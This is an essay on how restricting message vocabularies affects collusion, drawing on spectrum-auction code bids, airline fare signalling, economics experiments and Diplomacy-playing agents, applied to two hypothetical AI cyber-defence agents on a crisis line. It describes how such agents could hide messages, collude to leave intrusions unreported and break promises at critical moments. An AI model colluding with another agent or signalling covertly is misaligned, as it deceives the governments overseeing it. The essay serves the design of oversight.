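The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auctions licences to use radio frequencies. Between August 1996 and January 1997 it offered 1,479 of them at the same time, three in each of 493 local markets. In each round, a bidder could raise the price of any licence by entering a bid in whole dollars. The FCC then published every bid and the bidder's name. The auction ended when a round passed without a new bid.

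Many bids ran into the millions, so the last three digits hardly affected the price, and three digits were enough to hold a market number. In *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, Cramton and Schwartz (1999) reconstructed a contest between USWest and McLeod for Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378.

| Round | Rochester (378) | Waterloo, Iowa | Marshalltown, Iowa |
|---|---|---|---|
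| 24 | | McLeod $287,000 | McLeod $56,000 |
| 58 | McLeod $795,000 | | |
| 59 | USWest $875,000 | USWest $313,378 | |
| 60 | | McLeod $345,000 | |
| 62 | McLeod $963,000 | | |
| 64 | USWest $1,059,000 | | USWest $62,378 |
| 65 | | | McLeod $69,000 |

USWest's bid on Waterloo was a threat. Its last three digits were the market number for Rochester, which USWest wanted McLeod to leave. McLeod had to bid $58,000 more than before to get Waterloo back. When McLeod bid on Rochester again anyway, USWest made the same kind of bid in Marshalltown and in other Iowa markets not shown in the table. McLeod then gave up Rochester. Identifying one of 493 markets can convey up to 8.9 bits, and the digits added at most $999 to a bid.

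Cramton and Schwartz searched all 23,157 bids for this pattern and found 37 bouts of retaliation, 23 with market numbers and 14 without. The retaliating bidder got the licence it wanted about half the time in both groups (12 of 23 and 7 of 14). Market numbers made a threat clearer, but a rival could usually work out what it was about from the timing. AT&T put a market number in its early bids but later retaliated without one, perhaps because it had more to lose if the FCC noticed.

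Only six of the 153 bidders started more than one bout, but those six won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered. After adjustment for differences between markets, they paid about $3.06 per person covered on two of the three sets of licences, while other bidders paid $4.41. But the licences they won by retaliating were not much cheaper than expected. One estimate put the loss on those licences at $17.5 million, in an auction that raised more than $2 billion. Cramton and Schwartz suspect that threats nobody had to carry out had a larger effect. They acknowledge that the evidence is circumstantial, and the six may have paid less for other reasons.

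### A menu of nine bids

The FCC soon replaced typed bids with a menu of amounts. *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) describes a typical version, in which a bidder could choose among nine amounts for each licence, ranging from the minimum acceptable bid to 80 to 90% above the current price. The FCC also limited how often bidders could withdraw bids, since a bidder could otherwise use a bid as a threat and withdraw it before it cost anyone money.

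A bidder choosing among nine amounts can still send up to 3.2 bits per bid, so three bids would be enough to identify any of the 493 markets. But signalling this way would be expensive. On a licence priced at $1 million, each step up the menu adds roughly $100,000 to what the bidder pays if nobody outbids it. Honest bidders lost very little by comparison. They had no use for the last three digits, and the menu prevented them from typing extra zeros by mistake, as several had done.

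Bajari and Yeo compared a spectrum auction that ended in 1996, in which bidders typed their bids, with three later ones in which they chose bids from a menu. The share of bids above the minimum fell from 48.7% to between 1 and 2% in the first two menu auctions, and to 0.03% in the third. Part of this fall was automatic because the menu ruled out small overbids, and by the third auction it offered no more than three amounts. Bids more than 5% above the minimum, which the nine-item menu still allowed, fell less sharply, from 4.3% to about 1%.

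The menu did not prevent retaliation. In a 2006 auction with nine-item menus, T-Mobile held the high bid on Hawaii from round 55 until a smaller company, Cavalier Wireless, outbid it. In round 117, T-Mobile retook Hawaii and also outbid Cavalier on Columbia, Missouri, its only bid there in the auction. Cavalier retook Columbia in the next round and never bid on Hawaii again. T-Mobile's Columbia bid appears to have been a threat, conveyed entirely through its choice of licence, which no auction can take away from bidders.

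In 2008 the FCC also stopped publishing bidders' names during the auction. It posted only the highest bid on each licence, so a company that lost its lead could not tell whom to punish. By Bajari and Yeo's strictest test, there were 38 bouts of retaliation in the 2006 auction and 17 in 2008. Because the 2008 auction had more than twice as many bids, the rate fell more steeply, from 23 bouts per 10,000 bids to about 5. Some of the 17 may be coincidences, since the bidders did not know who their targets were, but the test may have counted coincidences in 2006 too.

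Bajari and Yeo do not credit the new rules with the whole change. The licences and the companies were different, the later auctions had higher opening prices, and bidders may have found less obvious ways to collude. Hiding the names also made bidding harder for honest companies. MetroPCS argued that small companies needed to know who else was bidding so they could reassure their lenders about what a licence was worth.

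### Offers and threats in a fare database

U.S. airlines sent their fares to the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which they owned. The company sent them on to the reservation systems that travel agents used and to the other airlines. A fare could have a first ticket date, before which nobody could buy it, and a last ticket date, after which it was supposed to disappear. The dates were given in footnotes, each with a short code.

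The government sued eight airlines and the Airline Tariff Publishing Company in December 1992, and the last of them settled in March 1994. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994) describes how the government believed the airlines had negotiated. An airline that wanted to raise fares would list the higher ones with a first ticket date a week or two away. It lost no customers, because the old fares were still on sale. The other airlines could list the same fares with the same date, propose different ones or do nothing. If they had not all agreed as the date approached, the airline postponed the increase. One Continental employee wrote that increases could be "delayed again and again" until every airline was cooperating.

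Airlines could also use the same fields to make threats. In April 1989 American Airlines offered a discount on a few of its daily flights between Dallas and Chicago, and Delta extended the discount to all its flights on the route. American matched Delta, but with a last ticket date only a few days away. It then listed the same low fares between Dallas and Atlanta, two of Delta's hubs, with the same footnote code and last ticket date. The shared code linked the two routes to signal that American would end the Atlanta discount if Delta limited the Chicago one. A Delta employee noted the "obvious retaliation". Delta limited its discount to two flights, and American withdrew the Atlanta fares before their last ticket date. Some travellers between Dallas and Chicago then paid up to $138 more for a round trip.

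The government said it had found more than fifty such agreements, affecting hundreds of routes. Investigators estimated the total overcharge between 1988 and 1992 at up to $1.9 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Six Airlines Settle Suit Over Fares* (1994). The airlines settled without admitting anything, so no court tested these claims.

### Which fields travellers needed

The spectrum bidders hid their messages in digits that had no other use, but the airlines used fields meant to inform the public, so the government had to decide which fields travellers needed.

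| Field | What it tells a traveller | Use between airlines | Rule in the 1994 judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ticket date | When a fare goes on sale | Proposes an increase | Banned |
| Last ticket date | When a fare ends | Offers to end a discount | Banned, except for advertised sales and for matching another airline's sale |
| Footnote code | Nothing; travel agents could not see it | Links fares on different routes | Allowed, but no empty notes and no two codes for the same note |
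| Fare code | Class and conditions | Can include a rival's initials | Allowed for class and conditions only |
| Travel dates | When the passenger can fly | Could link fares, if chosen arbitrarily | Allowed |
| Fare on sale now | The price | Punishes a rival by undercutting it | Allowed, unless its only purpose is to send a message |

The rule on footnote codes applies the cryptographers' remedy to airline fares by allowing only one valid form for each message. The judgment also barred the company from sending fare changes to the airlines before the reservation systems received them, which would have given the airlines a private channel.

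To check whether ticket dates were really meant for travellers, the government compared them with when fares actually ended. The dates were wrong 54% of the time. In 28% of cases the fare was still on sale fifteen days or more after it was supposed to end, and in 13% the airline withdrew it early. An overseer could check a crisis line similarly by recording how often an agent that says "withdrawing" actually withdraws. If an agent's messages have no connection to what it does next, it is either lying to the receiver or using the messages as a code for something else.

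The last row of the table was the most difficult to enforce. The judgment allowed an airline to set any fare on any route, including a low fare on a rival's favourite route, because competition is supposed to produce low fares. It banned fares that existed only to communicate, such as one that no traveller would choose because an otherwise identical fare was cheaper. To apply that rule in less obvious cases, somebody has to judge why an airline set a price.

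### Fares after the settlement

*Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?* (Miller, 2010) compared parts of the market that the case was more and less likely to affect. Fares fell in response to the investigation and rose again after the settlement, while the number of tickets sold in the affected markets declined. Miller concluded that the case had "at best a temporary effect" on collusion.

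The timing suggests that the risk of getting caught brought fares down, rather than the shorter vocabulary. According to the government, the airlines were still using the database in the old way when the government sued in December 1992, so they had all their ticket dates and footnotes when the investigation began. Fares rose once the risk had passed, even though the airlines then had fewer ways to communicate. Without the judgment, fares might have risen further.

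The airlines also had other ways to signal. *More on Signaling and Anti-Trust*, a travel blog post by Leff, describes a later government complaint that American was announcing future fare changes and waiting to see whether other airlines matched them. In 2023, government lawyers trying to block a merger between JetBlue and Spirit said that airlines were still signalling through the same database. Air Freight News explains that the practice, known as "flashing", involves changing a price and then quickly cancelling the change. It needs no ticket date or footnote. Airlines can also signal outside the database. When every large established airline on a route had talked to investors about "capacity discipline", they offered about 2% fewer seats on that route. The phrase is in effect a one-message vocabulary, which airlines use in public with investors who have a legitimate interest in hearing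 it.

### A cartel that needs two messages

The ticket dates allowed airlines to negotiate an agreement. Communication can also help a cartel detect members who secretly cut prices, and this may need even fewer messages. *On Communication and Collusion* (Awaya and Krishna, 2016) studies firms that can see neither the prices nor the sales of their rivals. A firm with poor sales can't tell whether a rival has undercut it or demand has fallen. The paper gives conditions under which firms can keep prices close to the monopoly level only if they report their sales to each other. Nobody verifies the reports, which need only two possible values, "high" and "low".

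In an invented example, two sellers set prices in repeated rounds. Each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another, so the sellers expect ten rounds. Each earns 5 a round on average if both keep their prices high, and 4.2 a round in a price war. A seller that secretly undercuts the other earns 6 in that round.

When both prices are high, each seller has high sales half the time, and the two sellers' sales match 95% of the time because they depend on the same customers. A secret price cut lowers the rival's chance of high sales to 40%. It also removes the correlation between their sales, so the cheat can no longer use its own sales to guess the rival's.

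Suppose first that the sellers do not communicate, and each threatens to start a price war after a round of low sales. Cheating raises the chance of a war from 50% to 60%. A war reduces a seller's expected total from at most 50 to 42, so the extra risk lowers the cheat's expected total by at most 0.8. This is less than the 1 it gains, so the threat does not deter cheating.

Now suppose that both sellers report "high" or "low" sales at the same moment after every round, and start a price war if the reports differ. Honest sellers run a 5% risk of a war in each round. A seller that cheats does best to report "low", which matches its rival's report 60% of the time, so it runs a 40% risk. The extra 35 percentage points cost it about 1.7, so cheating no longer pays. Each seller can expect to earn about 47.5 in total. A seller that has kept its price high has no reason to lie about its sales, because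 a true report matches the other seller's 95% of the time and a false one only 5%.

Members of the cartel that fixed the price of lysine, an animal-feed additive, in the early 1990s exchanged reports of this general kind. Each company phoned or mailed its sales to an employee of one member, Ajinomoto, who compiled a monthly scorecard. The companies reported actual quantities, but the theory suggests that one bit from each could have been enough under the right conditions. Those conditions are demanding, because the companies' sales must move together when their prices are similar and much less so when their prices differ. The theory also doesn't cover how the companies would agree on the scheme. Experiments are needed to find out whether AI pricing agents would arrive at a similar one.

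The cyber-defence agents could use any two entries on their eight-message list to mean "high" and "low". The fixed time slots that make it harder to signal through timing could even help them collude, because the scheme requires simultaneous reports. If one seller's report arrived first, a cheating seller could copy it. A designer could disrupt this scheme by making the agents take turns, although they might then find another.

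### Removing the carrier and removing the motive

Companies used ticket dates and the trailing digits of bids to send each other messages, because two companies earn more by dividing markets than by fighting over them. Removing one way of signalling works best when the next available one is expensive. Once spectrum bidders had to choose bids from a menu instead of typing them, a bidder had to risk real money to threaten a rival, since it might end up owning a licence it did not want. High opening prices increase that risk. The airlines had cheaper alternatives, because they could change a fare and cancel the change before many people had bought a ticket.

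Airlines also have more time than auction bidders to develop a new code after losing one. A spectrum auction lasts a few months at most, while airlines compete on the same routes every day for decades.

Cramton and Schwartz suggested reducing the motive to collude by attracting more competitors. The FCC had given small companies discounts on only one of three sets of licences, and extending the discounts to the other two would have brought in more bidders for those. With more bidders, a deal between any two is worth less, because a third can take the licence anyway. Fines and private lawsuits also reduce a cartel's expected earnings. American law lets victims of price-fixing sue for three times their losses.

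A crisis line between two states has only two parties, so adding competitors can't prevent collusion there. The governments would have to change what each agent gains from a side deal. If a government judges its cyber-defence agent by how few intrusions appear in the log, the agent benefits from a pact with its rival not to report them. If the government instead rewards the agent for every intrusion it finds and proves, the agent would lose rewards in each round by keeping the pact. But an agent rewarded for finding intrusions has less reason to accept that a stray scan was an accident.

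## Laboratory experiments: fixed messages against free chat

When regulators shortened the vocabularies of bidders and airlines, other things also changed, such as the risk of prosecution. Experimental economists can change the vocabulary alone. They have volunteers, mostly students, play games for money, and compare those who can send only fixed messages with those who can chat freely. If fixed messages were enough for players to coordinate but not to form a cartel, a closed list of messages could allow coordination while preventing collusion.

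### Announcing a move

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, studied two-player games with two stable outcomes, one better for both players than the other. Before choosing, one or both players could make a non-binding announcement of their move. In one type of game, the better outcome required a riskier move. Pairs always reached it when both players could make an announcement, but not always when only one could. In a second type, which also offered a cooperative move, announcements by one player helped more reliably than announcements by both.

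Players had little reason to lie in the risky game. *Communication in Games*, Agranov's survey of such experiments, describes it as a stag hunt in which the safe move gives the same payoff whatever the other player does, so a player who intends to play safe gains nothing by promising otherwise. Gary Charness tested a game in which a false promise does benefit the player who makes it, as it would a cyber-defence agent that intends to attack. When one player could make an announcement, the share of pairs reaching the better outcome rose from an average of 16% to between 38% and 86%, depending on the treatment. Across stag hunts with equal payoffs, Agranov finds that one-way announcements are highly effective and that two-way announcements have less consistent effects.

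*Restricted and free-form cheap-talk and the scope for efficient coordination* (Dugar and Shahriar, 2018) found no such benefit. In its stag hunts, players who could announce only their intentions did no better than players who could not communicate. When players could write anything, most senders gave a reason for choosing the efficient move. The eight-message list for the two cyber-defence agents does not let them give reasons.

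Unequal stakes also make announcements less useful. Agranov (2024) changed a stag hunt so that only one player gained from moving to the better outcome, and communication then had much less effect. A crisis may resemble this game if one side has far more to lose from a clash.

Who can send messages sometimes matters more than which messages they can send. In 1989, Cooper and colleagues studied players who wanted to coordinate but disagreed about how. Pairs succeeded 48% of the time without messages, 55% when both players could announce a move and 95% when only one could. If two agents each want the other to withdraw first, a channel could let a randomly chosen agent propose the order of withdrawal.

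In a coordination game that Agranov describes, Wang and Houser found that people used free text to convey both their intentions and their attitudes. A fixed message with a field for each worked as well as free text, and better than a fixed message with only one field.

### A menu with threats on it

Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, had 346 students play a cartel game in which, unlike in a stag hunt, cheating was tempting. Each game had two stages, and in each stage both players chose a low, medium or high price. If both chose the high price, each earned 60 in the first stage and 120 in the second. If one player chose the medium price in the first stage while the other chose the high price, the first player earned 114 and the other lost 24.

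The victim could retaliate in the second stage, where each player earned 90 if both chose the medium price and 30 if both chose the low price. The table gives a player's earnings if its partner chooses the high price in the first stage and both choose the same price in the second.

| First-stage choice | Second-stage response | First stage | Second stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High price | Both choose high | 60 | 120 | 180 |
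| Medium price | Both choose high (forgiveness) | 114 | 120 | 234 |
| Medium price | Both choose medium (mild punishment) | 114 | 90 | 204 |
| Medium price | Both choose low (harsh punishment) | 114 | 30 | 144 |

Only the harsh punishment makes cheating unprofitable. If both players expect that punishment after any cheating, the cartel becomes an assurance game. A player then does better by keeping the agreement if they are at least 66% sure that the other will keep it rather than undercut with the medium price. The threshold was almost the same for the two cyber-defence agents.

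Each student played 20 games, with a new partner each time and no messages in the first ten. By the tenth game, only 4% chose the high price in the first stage. Some groups could then send fixed messages, and others could chat freely. One fixed vocabulary let players suggest first-stage prices for themselves and their partner. A longer one also let them suggest what to do in the second stage, depending on whether both had followed the first suggestion, so they could make threats.

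Both vocabularies revived collusion only briefly. By the last game, almost no players with the shorter vocabulary chose the high price, and 12% of those with the longer one did. Players who could chat before the first stage also chose the high price less often for several games, but the share choosing it recovered to 72%.

Players with fixed threats could threaten the low price but rarely did. Explicit threats appeared in 24% of their pairs, compared with 18% of the pairs who chatted. Of the fixed threats, 90% named the medium price, while every explicit threat in the chat before the first stage named the low price. A player who cheated and was punished with the medium price still earned 204 instead of 180. Players who received a threat went on to cheat on 65% of their agreements, compared with 56% for players who received none.

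This weakens the case for a short list. The vocabulary still allowed an effective threat, because naming one of three prices takes only 1.6 bits. The students chose the wrong price, a mistake that a program able to add up the totals in the table could avoid. Only about half the pairs with fixed messages agreed on first-stage prices, compared with nearly all the pairs who could chat, but this difference doesn't explain the result. When Cooper and Kühn later let players take several turns with fixed messages, agreements became much more common but collusion did not.

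### What people wrote in the chat

Players in the chat proposed prices, appealed to their mutual benefit, asked for trust and complained about earlier partners. Cooper and Kühn had two assistants classify the messages and then estimated how each kind related to cheating. A player who received an explicit threat was 26 percentage points less likely to cheat. Players who sent such a threat were 40 points less likely to cheat, and those who promised to be trustworthy were 19 points less likely. Receiving such a promise made no measurable difference.

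Players who could also chat between the two stages colluded more often and more steadily than any others. In theory this chat should destroy the cartel, because after somebody cheats both players earn more by forgiving than by punishing, so neither should believe a threat to punish. Many players did forgive. After one player had cheated, somebody suggested the high price in 89% of the conversations, and both players in 64% of those pairs then chose it.

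Cooper and Kühn's explanation is that people dislike being told off. Among players whose partner had cheated them, 73% complained. Of the 76 players in this treatment, 56 never received such a complaint, and they cheated on 2% of their agreements. The other 20 cheated on about half of theirs and did not improve after being scolded. When Cooper and Kühn replaced the chat between the stages with a fixed message that could not express blame, collusion neither rose nor fell.

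Insults may not affect AI agents, but excuses could. Conversations after cheating included an apology 48% of the time and a rationalization 45% of the time. The "accident" message on the crisis list can serve as both. Two colluding agents could use this message to restore their bargain after one cheats. The message could also weaken the bargain, because an agent that expects forgiveness risks less by cheating.

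### One price or a whole conversation

Cooper and Kühn's players changed partners after every game. In *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion*, Harrington, Hernan-Gonzalez and Kujal (2016) kept the same sellers together for at least 40 periods, as in a real market. The price would be 54 or 55 under full competition and 102 under a monopoly. Some sellers could each announce one price before every period but did not have to charge it. Others could chat for 60 seconds. The table gives average market prices in periods 21 to 40, when the sellers had some experience.

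| Sellers | No messages | Price announcements | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, equal costs | 69.5 | 79.5 | 98.9 |
| Two, unequal costs | 63.0 | 70.6 | 99.5 |
| Three, equal costs | 56.3 | 57.7 | Not tested |
| Four, equal costs | Not tested | 59.2 | 93.4 |

Of the twelve pairs with equal costs and announcements, five charged identical high prices, while another five stayed near the competitive price despite some attempts to raise it. On average, pairs with announcements charged the same price, above the competitive level, in 9 of the last 20 periods, compared with 3.5 for pairs without messages. With so few pairs, some of the difference may be due to chance.

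A small difference in costs prevented this coordination. Both sellers could produce up to 102 units, but one could make 18 of them cheaply and the other only 6. Announcements still raised their average price, but the sellers matched prices in only about 3 of the last 20 periods, and no pair settled into steady high profits.

Harrington and colleagues suggest that sellers with different costs may want to divide sales unequally, which they can propose in chat but not through a price announcement. Of the twelve unequal pairs who chatted, seven settled on identical prices near the monopoly level and three coordinated on different prices. In one of those three, the sellers took turns staying out of the market. In another, the seller with the lower price limited its sales so that its rival would still have customers.

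Collusion was limited partly because the sellers had no chance to agree on a code for dividing sales. They could have used some of the prices they announced as such a code, since an announcement of any whole price from 0 to 150 can carry 7.2 bits, more than twice as much as one choice from eight messages. Two agents that had agreed on a code in earlier contact would not have this problem.

Announcements had almost no effect when there were three or four sellers. With three, a seller who believes another's announcement must also trust the third seller to believe it. A crisis line between two parties lacks this protection against collusion.

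Harrington and colleagues acknowledge that real airlines seem to have colluded through announcements even though they differed from each other much more. The extra fields in the fare database and the airlines' years of practice may explain this.

### A promise in the sender's own words

The same restrictions may weaken honest reassurance. *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008), a working paper published in 2010 as "Bare Promises", tested a ready-made promise in a trust game. Player A can opt out, which gives both players 5, or trust player B. If A trusts B, B chooses between a cooperative action, "Roll", and a selfish one. Chance can leave A with a low payoff even if B cooperates, so A can't tell bad luck from betrayal. A government whose alarm has just gone off faces a similar uncertainty.

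In Charness and Dufwenberg's earlier version of the game, B could write a free-form message, which made A somewhat more willing to trust. In the new version, B could send only "I promise to choose Roll", or nothing. They found the bare promise much less effective, and Agranov reports that it did not make A more willing to trust.

"I am withdrawing" is also a bare promise. If the result applies to crisis messages, a closed list makes side deals harder but also makes reassurance less convincing. A ready-made promise takes no thought to send, so a receiver may learn little about the sender from it. Better wording would not fix this, because an untrustworthy sender could choose it too.

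*Cheap Talk is not Cheap*, by Aghadadashli, Kirchsteiger and Legros, reports an experiment in which players could signal that they intended to cooperate, either free of charge or at a cost. Some players always did better by choosing the harmful action, much like the committed aggressors in the arms-race model. Others wanted to match their partner and did best if both cooperated. For any given combination of signals, these players cooperated more often when signals were costly. But more players sent the signal when it was free, and as a result the matching players achieved mutual cooperation more often with free signals than with costly ones. A fixed message of reassurance can therefore be useful, at least among people, some of whom keep promises even when they would gain by breaking them.

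Free text doesn't make people more honest about what they know, either. In experiments with numerical messages, senders tend to exaggerate, but they also reveal more than theory predicts. In *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, Minozzi and Woon (2025) found that both habits persist when senders write in ordinary language. A's agent would probably still overstate the damage to its system even if it could describe that damage in its own words.

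### The same messages in different games

The best evidence that messages affect coordination and collusion differently comes from experiments that keep the messages the same and change the payoffs. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2002) used a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and a game of chicken. According to Agranov's survey, which includes their results, announcing an intended move helps considerably in most stag hunts but has little or no effect in a prisoner's dilemma.

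Results from the game of Chicken suggest that this does not apply to every crisis. In Chicken, each player wants the other to give way, and both do worst if neither does. Two navies contesting a strait may be in this position. Duffy and Feltovich's players reached one of the game's two stable outcomes 48% of the time without announcements and 53% with them.

People therefore need less communication to coordinate in a simple stag hunt than to form a cartel, but this difference doesn't hold between de-escalation and collusion in general. Some crises need more than an announced intention, and two similar sellers who meet repeatedly can sometimes collude without a full conversation. Part of the difference also arises because people make mistakes and lack shared codes, which may be less of an obstacle for software.

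Agranov's survey suggests that limiting how often the agents can talk could hinder collusion without shortening the list of allowed messages. Lee and Hoffman found that sellers needed to keep talking to sustain high prices, which tended to fall in rounds without communication. This favours a channel that opens only when an alarm goes off, even though the agents would get less practice using it.

Another way to prevent collusion is to limit what the agents can give each other. Agranov and Yariv let bidders in one-off auctions chat freely and found that chat alone had a limited effect on prices. When bidders could also pay each other afterwards, the item sold for nothing in over 70% of the auctions. Two cyber-defence agents don't need money to collude this way, because either can reward the other by overlooking an intrusion.

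## Trained agents: Diplomacy players and learned codes

Software may use a fixed vocabulary differently than the students in those experiments did. Programmers have long written fixed negotiating languages for programs that play the board game Diplomacy, and researchers have given agents meaningless symbols to see whether they would invent a code.

### A language for seven powers

Diplomacy has seven players, each controlling a European power before the First World War. A player wins by holding more than half of the map's supply centres. In each round the players negotiate, often in private, and then reveal their moves simultaneously. The rules don't require them to keep their promises. Two armies of equal strength block each other, so a player usually needs a neighbour's support to advance.

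DAIDE's *Diplomacy AI Development Environment Message Syntax* defines a language of three-letter tokens in which programs can negotiate. Each game runs at one level of the language. Programs cannot talk at level 0. Level 10 adds messages about peace and alliances, and higher levels add questions, accusations and conditional offers. The game server returns any message that contains a token above the game's level, much as a gateway on a crisis line would.

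| Message | Meaning | Level |
|---|---|---|
| PRP (PCE (ENG FRA)) | Proposes peace between England and France | 10 |
| PRP (ALY (ENG FRA) VSS (GER)) | Proposes that England and France ally against Germany | 10 |
| PRP (DMZ (ENG FRA) (ECH)) | Proposes that both keep out of the English Channel | 20 |
| PRP (SCD (ENG HOL DEN) (FRA BEL MUN)) | Proposes that England take Holland and Denmark, and France take Belgium and Munich | 40 |
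| SRY, with the broken promise attached | Apologizes for going back on it | 80 |

The other player can answer YES, REJ (no) or BWX, which means that the matter is none of the sender's business.

Peace and alliance are at the same level of the vocabulary, and deleting the alliance token would not protect Germany. England and France could still make peace and agree to empty the Channel. Each could then send the forces it had been using to guard against the other towards Germany, even though Germany appears in neither message. Two cyber-defence agents that agree to leave each other alone free up resources in the same way.

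According to the specification, the peace token has "only a vague definition", so every programmer has to supply one. *Coding Press*, a set of notes last revised in 2013 by the programmer of Albert, a Diplomacy program, defines a breach of peace as moving into a province that contains Albert's units or supply centres, or helping someone else to do so. Moving into some empty provinces also counts, such as Wales when Albert plays England. A program with a narrower definition could enter Wales without breaching peace by its own definition, but Albert would treat the move as an act of war and cancel every other agreement. Albert can also lie by answering YES to an enemy's proposal that it would otherwise reject, which it sometimes does.

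Players can also hide messages in the language. PCE (ENG FRA) and PCE (FRA ENG) mean the same thing, so the order can carry one bit, and a proposal of peace among all seven powers can carry 12.3 bits because there are 5,040 ways to order them. DAIDE also includes a free-text message for matters such as a bad connection. Under the rules, players should not use it to negotiate, but the server can enforce this only by refusing all such messages.

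### What negotiating gained, and what cheating gained

DeepMind researchers later replaced the vague peace token with exact contracts. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) added one of two negotiating protocols to agents that had learned the game without communication.

Under the first, Mutual Proposal, the only contract a pair of agents can make is a promise of peace for the coming turn, which takes effect if both offer it. Peace means that neither agent moves into a province the other occupies, enters or holds the other's supply centres, or helps anyone else do so.

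Under the second protocol, Propose-Choose, each agent can offer every other agent a contract that specifies all the moves both will make next turn. Each agent then chooses one of the contracts it has offered or received, and a pair has an agreement only if both choose the same one. The agents find contracts to offer by simulating the next turn under many possible contracts and looking for those that benefit both sides.

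At first the agents had to keep their contracts. In games that mixed negotiators with silent agents, negotiators won up to 56% more often under Mutual Proposal and up to 2.49 times as often under Propose-Choose. Their advantage grew with the number of negotiators. Assuming one winner per game, these ratios imply that a silent agent facing six negotiators won about 10% of games under Mutual Proposal and 6% under Propose-Choose, compared with an equal share of 14%. Under Mutual Proposal, an agent could only choose whether to offer each neighbour peace, but this was enough to put the silent player at a disadvantage.

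Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break their contracts. The more sophisticated ones, called Conditional Deviators, assumed that their partners would keep the contract and chose the best reply, even if it broke the contract. They won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

Two defences reduced that advantage. Some agents stopped negotiating with any player that had broken a contract with them. Others, called Sanctioning Agents, spent the rest of the game trying to lower the contract-breaker's chance of winning as well as raise their own. When most players were Sanctioning Agents, they won more often than Conditional Deviators did.

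The last test used the Learned Deviator, an agent that kept its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one was large enough and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively.

| Learned Deviator against six Sanctioning Agents | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of first breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
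| Games won after a breach | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Wins compared with a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% more | 1.0% more |

The 99.8% figure is less reassuring for a crisis channel than it looks, because the rare broken promises came when they did the most damage. A government would care more about whether a "holding" message is true on the night of a possible attack than about how accurate such messages are on average over a year.

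Punishment also makes harmful agreements more reliable, because a Sanctioning Agent enforces a peace whatever its purpose. Cartel members likewise enforce price agreements by punishing price cuts. Punishing every breach could be dangerous if some breaches were accidental. Agents in the experiment could see every move, so they never had to decide whether a partner had broken a contract or a sensor had failed. In *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, Bachrach and Kramár (2022), two of the researchers, list imperfect information among the questions the study left open.

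Sanctioning also hurts the agent that does it, and Kramár and colleagues found that agents might gradually stop. They suggested that repeated games or a record of each player's reputation could help. An older framework avoided the problem by not letting players break their deals, which could cover orders and demilitarized zones, according to *Agent Madoff* (2019). Rival governments have no referee to enforce their agreements in this way.

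### From fixed tokens to free text

Diplomacy research has since moved mainly to free text. Meta's Cicero, which also appeared in 2022, negotiated with people in English, scored more than twice the average in an online league and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) notes that the original results did not show whether Cicero succeeded because of its language or its strategy. Another Meta agent, Diplodocus, played a version without messages. A professional player interviewed for *AI Finds A Way* (2026) said that Diplodocus greatly raised the standard of play in that version, where players make some moves mainly to show each other what they intend.

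General-purpose language models have proved much less reliable than the Learned Deviator. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) counted the promises that models made in free text and then broke in their next orders. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51.2%. The models broke promises of support or joint attack most often. These preliminary figures come from eight games per model and include promises that a model simply failed to act on.

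Even Gemini 2.5 Flash therefore kept only 64.8% of its promises, just below the two-thirds threshold at which holding becomes worthwhile for the two cyber-defence agents.

Fixed proposals do not settle a conflict if the players would rather fight. In the two-player war game from *Age of LLM* (2026), language models could send free-form messages and formal proposals. The models accepted 3 of 46 ceasefires, 1 of 14 peace offers and 3 of 59 ultimatums. Peace was worth one point to each side, and a win was worth three. If a loss is worth nothing, a player should refuse peace whenever it thinks its chance of winning is above one third. Two evenly matched players should therefore both refuse, however clear the offer is.

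### Symbols that only partners could use

Programmers supplied the meanings in the Diplomacy languages. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) asked whether agents would create meanings for themselves. Two agents had to divide a random collection of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each knew how much it valued each item, but not how much the other did. They took turns until one accepted the other's latest proposal, and both got nothing if they ran out of turns.

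The agents had up to two communication channels. One carried proposed divisions, which bound the sender if the other agent accepted. The other carried strings of symbols that had no set meaning and were not binding. Self-interested agents learned to maximize their own reward, while prosocial agents learned to maximize the pair's total. The table shows the average share of the best possible joint reward that each kind of pair achieved.

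| Agents | No messages | Free symbols only | Proposals and free symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 77% | 75% | 87% |
| Prosocial | 95% | 99% | 92% |

Self-interested agents that could send only the free symbols did no better than with no messages. They mostly sent a single symbol repeatedly and randomly alternated in claiming everything. When they could see each other's proposals, they made concessions and reached a fairly even division.

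Prosocial agents developed a working code in which the second agent to move described how much it valued the items, and the first used this to work out a good division. Cao and colleagues trained a separate program to guess those values from the messages. It got 81% right for prosocial pairs and 25% for self-interested pairs, compared with about 20% by chance.

Symbols without set meanings therefore helped the partners but not the rivals. On a crisis line, such symbols would be more useful to colluding agents than to honest rivals, because colluding agents have less conflict with each other. The result supports giving every entry on a crisis list a clear meaning and leaving no spare codes. But the proposals were binding as well as fixed in meaning, so the experiment cannot show whether rivals could have used non-binding messages with fixed meanings.

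*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a review of the field, reports a similar failure of cheap talk among self-interested agents in other games. But self-interested agents can sometimes develop a code when their interests only partly conflict. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) describes a game in which a sender and a receiver prefer different points on a circle. Their interests are identical when the points coincide and opposed when the points are 180° apart. Agents using standard learning methods communicated less as the angle grew, and hardly at all at 120° or more.

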